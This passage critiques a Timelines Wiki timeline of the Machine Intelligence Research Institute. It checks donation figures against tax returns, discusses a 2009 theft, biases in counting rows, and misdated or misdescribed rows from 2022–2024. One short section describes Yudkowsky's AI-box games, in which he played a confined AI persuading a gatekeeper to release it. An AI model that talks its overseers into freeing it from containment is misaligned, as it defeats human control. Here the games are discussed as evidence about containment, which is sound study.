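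The rows also start too late to show how much a fundraiser normally raised. They omit the summer 2015 fundraiser, which Soares (2015) reported had raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any before it. Compared with that total, the 2019 result looks like a return to an earlier level. MIRI then held no formal fundraiser until 2025, which MIRI (2024) attributed partly to the large gifts of 2020 and 2021. The 2025 fundraiser raised about $3.4 million with matching, the most in MIRI's history, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

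Several large gifts outside the fundraisers are missing as well:

- $250,000 over three years from the Future of Life Institute, which MIRI's *July 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced.
- $1.01 million from an anonymous Ethereum investor in 2017, MIRI's largest donation up to then.
- $1.02 million from a second anonymous Ethereum investor and $489,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which MIRI (2018) reported.
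- About $275,000 from an anonymous donor in 2020, which MIRI announced alongside grants that do have a row.

The 2017 gift is the oddest omission. The timeline cites the MIRI post that announced it, whose title ends with "and a major donation", but only as a source for the researchers' departures. Yet a $50,000 grant from 2019 has its own row. The compilers considered adding more of the largest donations, since the to-do list has an item for them.

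A smaller discrepancy concerns the second round of grants in 2020 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the investor Jaan Tallinn helps to finance. The timeline lists $543,000 from Tallinn, while MIRI reported $563,000. MIRI's figure is probably the full award, because adding the $340,000 from the first round gives the $903,000 that MIRI reported for the year. The other $20,000 may have come from the fund itself, which contributed the same amount in the first round.

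The largest sums in the timeline are from May 2021. An anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency that MIRI sold for $15,592,829, and Buterin gave ether worth $4,378,159, for a total of $19,970,988. MIRI's own pages conflict over who the anonymous donor was. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) identifies the donor as the investor who gave $1.01 million in 2017, but *Transparency and Financials* lists one investor who gave in 2018 and 2021 and "a different" one who gave in 2017. One of these must be wrong, so they aren't a reliable basis for working out how much either person has given.

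### Why these sums are not yearly income

The table shows whether the timeline's rows for each year add up to MIRI's income. It compares the yearly sums, in millions of dollars, with the Form 990 figures in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, published by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom.

| Year | Gifts, grants and fundraisers in the timeline | Revenue on Form 990 | Expenses on Form 990 |
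|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 6.25 | 5.94 | 2.12 |
| 2018 | 0.95 | 5.71 | 3.66 |
| 2019 | 3.36 | 4.76 | 6.05 |
| 2020 | 8.99 | 7.84 | 7.72 |
| 2021 | 19.97 | 25.56 | 6.81 |

The rows add up to about four fifths of the revenue over the five years, a larger share than the missing gifts would suggest. They are unreliable for single years, and the worst is 2018, when the timeline has less than a fifth of what MIRI reported. The missing gifts from that year explain some of the gap, and payments from the three-year grant of 2017 may explain more of it.

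Multi-year grants cause the opposite error in 2020. The timeline lists the whole $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy under February, but in December MIRI counted only $4.38 million as received from Open Philanthropy that year.

MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of its largest 2021 gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. The timeline's row mentions this restriction, but a reader who forgets it could misread MIRI's tax returns. Contributions on the returns fell from $25.8 million in 2021 to $1.6 million in 2022, so MIRI seems to have recorded the whole gift in the year it arrived. Its expenses in 2022 were still $5.3 million.

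Expenses are therefore a better guide to the size of MIRI's operations. The timeline doesn't include budgets, but one of its sources, MIRI's 2020 update, does. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because of the cost of moving staff during the pandemic, and between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. Its tax returns show that it spent $7.7 million in 2020 and $6.8 million in 2021.

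### The theft

Two rows labelled Financial cover the theft that Karnofsky mentioned, so anyone counting Financial rows will count it twice. One, dated November 2009, cites the Singularity Institute's Form 990 for that year, in which the institute reported discovering that month that a contractor had misappropriated assets. The other gives the amount, $118,803, and attributes the theft to two former employees. Timelines Wiki's editors quote the conflicting sources in the footnotes but do not try to reconcile them.

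The first conflict is over the year of the theft. In a comment from May 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that someone had stolen $118,000 "in 2010 before SI noticed". The year is almost certainly a slip, since the tax return dates the discovery to November 2009 and Muehlhauser did not arrive until 2011. Amy Willey Labenz's career also fits the earlier date. Labenz began an internship in September 2009, uncovered the theft in November and became chief compliance officer in December, partly as a result. One source for this is Labenz's own recollection from 2022, but the footnotes also cite an old page of the institute's accomplishments for the December appointment. The evidence is better for when the institute found the theft than for when it began, so "discovered in 2009" is the safest wording.

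The sources differ on who was responsible. The return mentions one contractor. In his July 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser wrote that two former employees had taken the money and that the institute had won stipulated judgments, court orders whose terms both sides accept, against both of them. Muehlhauser is the better source for the number of people, because by then the institute had taken both to court. The return may be more reliable on whether they were contractors or employees, since the distinction matters for tax and people often ignore it in conversation. The institute may have known of only one person when it prepared the return, but none of the quoted sources confirms this.

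In May 2012, Muehlhauser said the institute had judgments for much of the money and was waiting for court dates over the rest. By July, he said, it had judgments for the full amount but had recovered only several thousand dollars. The timeline doesn't record whether the rest was ever repaid.

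## Checking the timeline: counts, errors and gaps

Adding up the gifts in the timeline gives a poor estimate of MIRI's yearly income, and counting its rows is also a poor way to measure how much MIRI did. The compilers' sample questions include whether MIRI did more between 2010 and 2013 or between 2014 and 2017, which they list as difficult or impossible to answer. Timelines Wiki's *Representativeness of events in timelines* explains that writers add events as they read, follow references and run searches, so events that are easy to find and have definite dates are included more often than others. Nobody formally tests whether the result is representative.

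### Counting rows

The timeline has 52 rows for 2010–2013 and 55 for 2014–2017, counting each row under the year it starts. Which period has more depends on which rows one counts.

| Rows counted | 2010–2013 | 2014–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 55 |
| All except web domains and social media | 38 | 55 |
| All except workshops | 46 | 36 |
| All except both | 32 | 36 |

Fourteen rows cover web domains and social media, such as where singularity.org redirected and when MIRI opened a YouTube account. All 14 are in the earlier period, and 11 rely at least partly on pages that an editor looked up on 4 July 2017. These rows come mostly from one day's searching, so they don't mean that MIRI was busier in those years.

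The timeline has 19 rows for workshops in the later period and 6 in the earlier one. All 25 cite one source, MIRI's *Research Workshops*, which an editor looked up on 1 July 2017. That explains why the series stops in April 2017. The timeline lacks two workshops that MIRI later added to this source. The first, in November 2017, was on how MIRI's agent foundations research related to the work of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. The second, in July 2018, was for interns from MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

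Even a complete list would be a poor measure of activity, because the workshops got shorter. The one in April 2013 lasted three weeks and one in June 2016 lasted a day, but each has one row. By the timeline's dates, the 6 earlier workshops took up 58 days and the 19 later ones took up 56. Adding the missing weekend in November 2017 brings the later total to 58 days too.

The editors also changed how they recorded workshops. MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, held eight workshops on AI risk for computer scientists in 2018 and many more in 2019, but these all share one row. A reader who sorts by event type will see a burst of workshops in 2015 and 2016 and almost none after April 2017, although MIRI was still running many.

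Publications can mislead in the opposite direction, since an organisation that publishes more may end up with fewer rows. In Timelines Wiki's example of two think tanks, the editors included all the major publications of the Niskanen Center because there were only a handful. They at first left out those of the Ludwig von Mises Institute, which had published hundreds of books and thousands of articles with no clear sign of which ones mattered. MIRI is somewhere in between, and the lack of a rule for its publications may be why its 2014 research agenda is missing.

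Counting rows works for a series the editors listed in full. For example, the timeline has a row for every Singularity Summit, so a reader can safely conclude that there were seven.

### The AI-box games

Sorting by "AI box" gives a more misleading result. The timeline lists three of these games, in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005, and in all three Yudkowsky, playing the AI, persuaded the gatekeeper to release it. The timeline omits his last two games, which he lost. The first two games had stakes of $10 and $20, after which people began offering thousands of dollars to see whether he could persuade them too. He played three more, beating Carl Shulman and then losing to Russell Wallace and D. Alex, and stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

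Yudkowsky started the games to rebut the idea that people could keep a dangerous AI confined just by refusing to let it out. Three wins out of three would suggest that almost anyone gives in. Three out of five, with both losses at high stakes, is weaker evidence. Still, five games can't establish much either way when the players kept the contents secret. The rows for the three wins all cite the archive of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list. The losses may be missing because the compilers found no dated thread for them.

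### Errors in the rows for 2022–2024

The timeline has 16 rows for these years. Two cover Yudkowsky's interview with the podcast *Bankless* and his article in *TIME* magazine, both from early 2023. These rows are specific, and the *TIME* row quotes the article at length. They cite pages that an editor looked up in April and May 2024. The other 14 cite pages looked up in September 2024, and half of those rows have something wrong with them.

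Most of the events also appear in MIRI's own publications. MIRI announced its new leaders in October 2023 and published its strategy update the following January. Its newsletter had been on hold since July 2022 when Harlan Stewart revived it with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI published further issues in May (*May 2024 Newsletter*, 2024) and June (MIRI, 2024).

The timeline lists an outsider's post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, under June 2023, a year late. Christiano (2022) published it on 19 June 2022, two weeks after Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", to which it was partly a reply. The wrong date makes it look like a reaction to Yudkowsky's media appearances in spring 2023.

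| Date in the timeline | Event in the timeline | What the sources support |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2022 | MIRI announces a bounty for its Visible Thoughts Project | MIRI announced it in November 2021 |
| July 2022 | MIRI pauses its newsletter and public communications | Stewart mentions a pause only in the newsletter |
| April 2023 | MIRI changes its leaders | MIRI tried out the change from February and made it official in June |
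| 19 June 2023 | Christiano replies to Yudkowsky | Christiano replied on 19 June 2022 |
| 14 January 2024 | MIRI shifts towards theory and empirical validation | MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, in a post from 5 January (UTC) |
| 7 June 2024 | Rob Bensinger of MIRI criticises Daniel Kokotajlo's reading of Leopold Aschenbrenner | Bensinger argued against Aschenbrenner's own position, according to MIRI |
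| June 2024 | The agent foundations team leaves as its focus shifts | Soares and Yudkowsky changed their focus, and the team left to continue its work, according to MIRI |

The January 2024 row has the worst error, because it reverses the document's main point. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It therefore wanted major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and wanted to explain the danger to a broad audience. It would continue some research, but probably as a lower priority. MIRI also thought policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but less unlikely than any other plan it knew of. If governments would not agree to a halt, they could at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down dangerous projects later.

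The timeline instead describes MIRI as moving towards "more rigorous theoretical work and empirical validation". The closest match in the update is a footnote by Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's new research manager, who disagreed with the choice of priorities. Thiergart thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the longer run and wanted more of it, both empirical and theoretical. The editors should have caught the mistake from two other sources. MIRI opened its leadership announcement by explaining that technical research was no longer its top priority. In the April newsletter, which the row cites, Stewart calls public communication and policy change "our new top priority".

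The leadership row has the right people and titles. Malo Bourgon became chief executive, Soares president, Alex Vermeer chief operating officer and Yudkowsky chair of the board. But the announcement doesn't support the April date, and the row doesn't explain the change. According to MIRI, the new titles partly reflected existing practice, since Bourgon had long handled much of the daily management while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. Soares wrote that morale had been low in recent years and that Bourgon was better placed to use the political opportunities created by growing awareness of AI. The three men also disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate research budget.

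The timeline has too many rows for the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI wanted to train language models on stories annotated with the thoughts behind them, hoping the models would show more of their own reasoning. It offered $200,000 for a first dataset and another $1 million for one ten times as large. The timeline lists the announcement under 29 November 2021, the bounty under December 2021, and both again under 25 April 2022. The footnote to the last of these rows dates the same post to 25 April 2023.

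The row on the project's closure in May 2024 is better, but it omits half of MIRI's explanation. MIRI had also hoped that the bounty would attract someone who could build an organisation to produce the dataset with little supervision, because a lack of executive capacity was holding back many of its plans. That did not happen either, and by 2024 machine learning had advanced.

The July 2022 row is right about the newsletter. But its only source, that month's issue, opens by announcing three major new posts, which doesn't fit well with a pause in public communications. The row's explanation, that MIRI was refining its strategy, has some support. MIRI later said that it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans, but that it was also writing up its views for others to read.

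The row on Bensinger looks like a guess from the title of his post, which the footnote gives as "Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness". *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays that Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024, but the timeline describes the phrase as a technical topic in AI safety with "nuanced challenges". It also leaves out Bensinger's argument, which according to MIRI was that the US government should not race to build superintelligence and should instead lead an international alliance to halt progress towards it.

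The last row correctly records the agent foundations team's departure but muddles the cause. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and backed it within MIRI. As AI advanced, they became more pessimistic about whether this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with restricted funding. They decided that parting made the most sense, and Scott Garrabrant and the others planned to continue as independent researchers.

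Four of the seven faulty rows have a date that conflicts with their own footnote, so a reader can spot them without opening a source. These are the rows on the April 2022 bounty, Christiano, the strategy update and Bensinger. The footnote for Bensinger's post, for instance, dates it to May 2023, a year before the essays it answers.

Some of the other September rows are well supported. The one on MIRI's technical governance team follows Stewart's newsletter almost word for word, and a quotation from Yudkowsky in the news outlet *Semafor* matches the one in MIRI's May newsletter. The row on the governance team's submissions is more doubtful. MIRI lists three submissions, to a US telecommunications agency, the United Nations and the White House budget office. The timeline also describes the advice in them, but its footnotes link to the three bodies' own documents and MIRI's newsletter, not the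 submissions themselves.

### Naik's reviews

In December 2024 Naik wrote that many of the details felt "a bit LLM-y", like something ChatGPT would write, with a "triumphalist PR tone". Naik thought this was mostly a problem of tone rather than substance. That may be fair for the timeline as a whole, most of which is older than ChatGPT, but it understates the problems in the rows from September 2024.

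The tone and the errors may well have the same cause. The row on the submissions ends by praising MIRI's "strategic involvement in shaping international AI governance", which adds no facts. The descriptions of the strategy update and Bensinger's post read as if the writer had seen little more than the titles. This doesn't prove that an editor used a language model, since a careless person could have made the same mistakes. Rewording the rows would not be enough to correct them.

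Naik also complained that the timeline doesn't explain why MIRI changed focus around 2023, and suggested that ChatGPT had a lot to do with it. MIRI's account supports this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AI with few or no new ideas, so research looked less likely to succeed in time. Politics looked more promising because the public and policymakers were more receptive to warnings about extinction than MIRI had expected. The timeline has rows for the *TIME* article and the *Bankless* interview, but none for the release of ChatGPT.

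Naik's hardest request was for a way to show whether MIRI had lost influence in AI safety. Naik had the impression that it had, but wasn't sure, and suggested a table of how MIRI fared in the yearly reviews of AI safety charities that a writer called Larks published up to 2021. The timeline's existing data don't show whether this impression is right. The number of Google Scholar results for MIRI's name levelled off after 2017, which could still mean a shrinking share of a growing field. The last row labelled Influence is from March 2015, but the editors may have stopped using the label.

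The timeline also lacks some evidence of MIRI's influence. According to Stewart, Bourgon took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023 as one of sixteen people invited by a group of senators. Stewart also reported that Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. MIRI may have been losing influence over research while gaining some in politics, and a table based on research reviews would show only the loss.

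Another gap concerns where MIRI works. The timeline follows MIRI's plans to leave the San Francisco Bay Area up to July 2021, when MIRI decided to stay for the time being and let staff work remotely more often. Naik had the impression that MIRI later closed its offices and became a remote organisation, but did not know of a good public source for this.

An editor probably made two of the five changes Naik asked for in September: showing Soares's time as executive director as ending in 2023, and adding a row from December 2022 about how MIRI's researchers were responding to AI companies' safety plans. In December Naik did not repeat those requests but marked the other three as still outstanding: a summary by year, criteria for choosing events, and some treatment of MIRI's influence. Neither review mentions the wrong dates or the mistaken account of the strategy update, so a reader of a later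 copy should still check for them.

### After June 2024

Readers need other sources for everything after June 2024. A useful starting point for the rest of that year is an EA Forum question from Roko, who asked what MIRI was doing. A member of MIRI's communications team answered that it had a technical governance team, was doing much less alignment research than before, and did some work in Washington, though its charitable status limited that work. They added that MIRI had spent much of the year shifting to policy and communications.

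Roko also quoted MIRI's purpose from the latest tax return he could find. The wording matches the statement that the timeline gives for 2013–2015, including the odd word "leasers". So the error is probably MIRI's own, and MIRI kept the statement for years longer than the row suggests.

The governance team later published a research agenda, which Bourgon said was meant to describe the strategic landscape of AI development and catalogue the important questions for governance. The timeline mentions the team's launch but not the agenda. It also mentions, only as a plan, the book for general readers that became *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, published in September 2025. Readers looking for MIRI's position since then can start with its newsletter and the Media page on its website.
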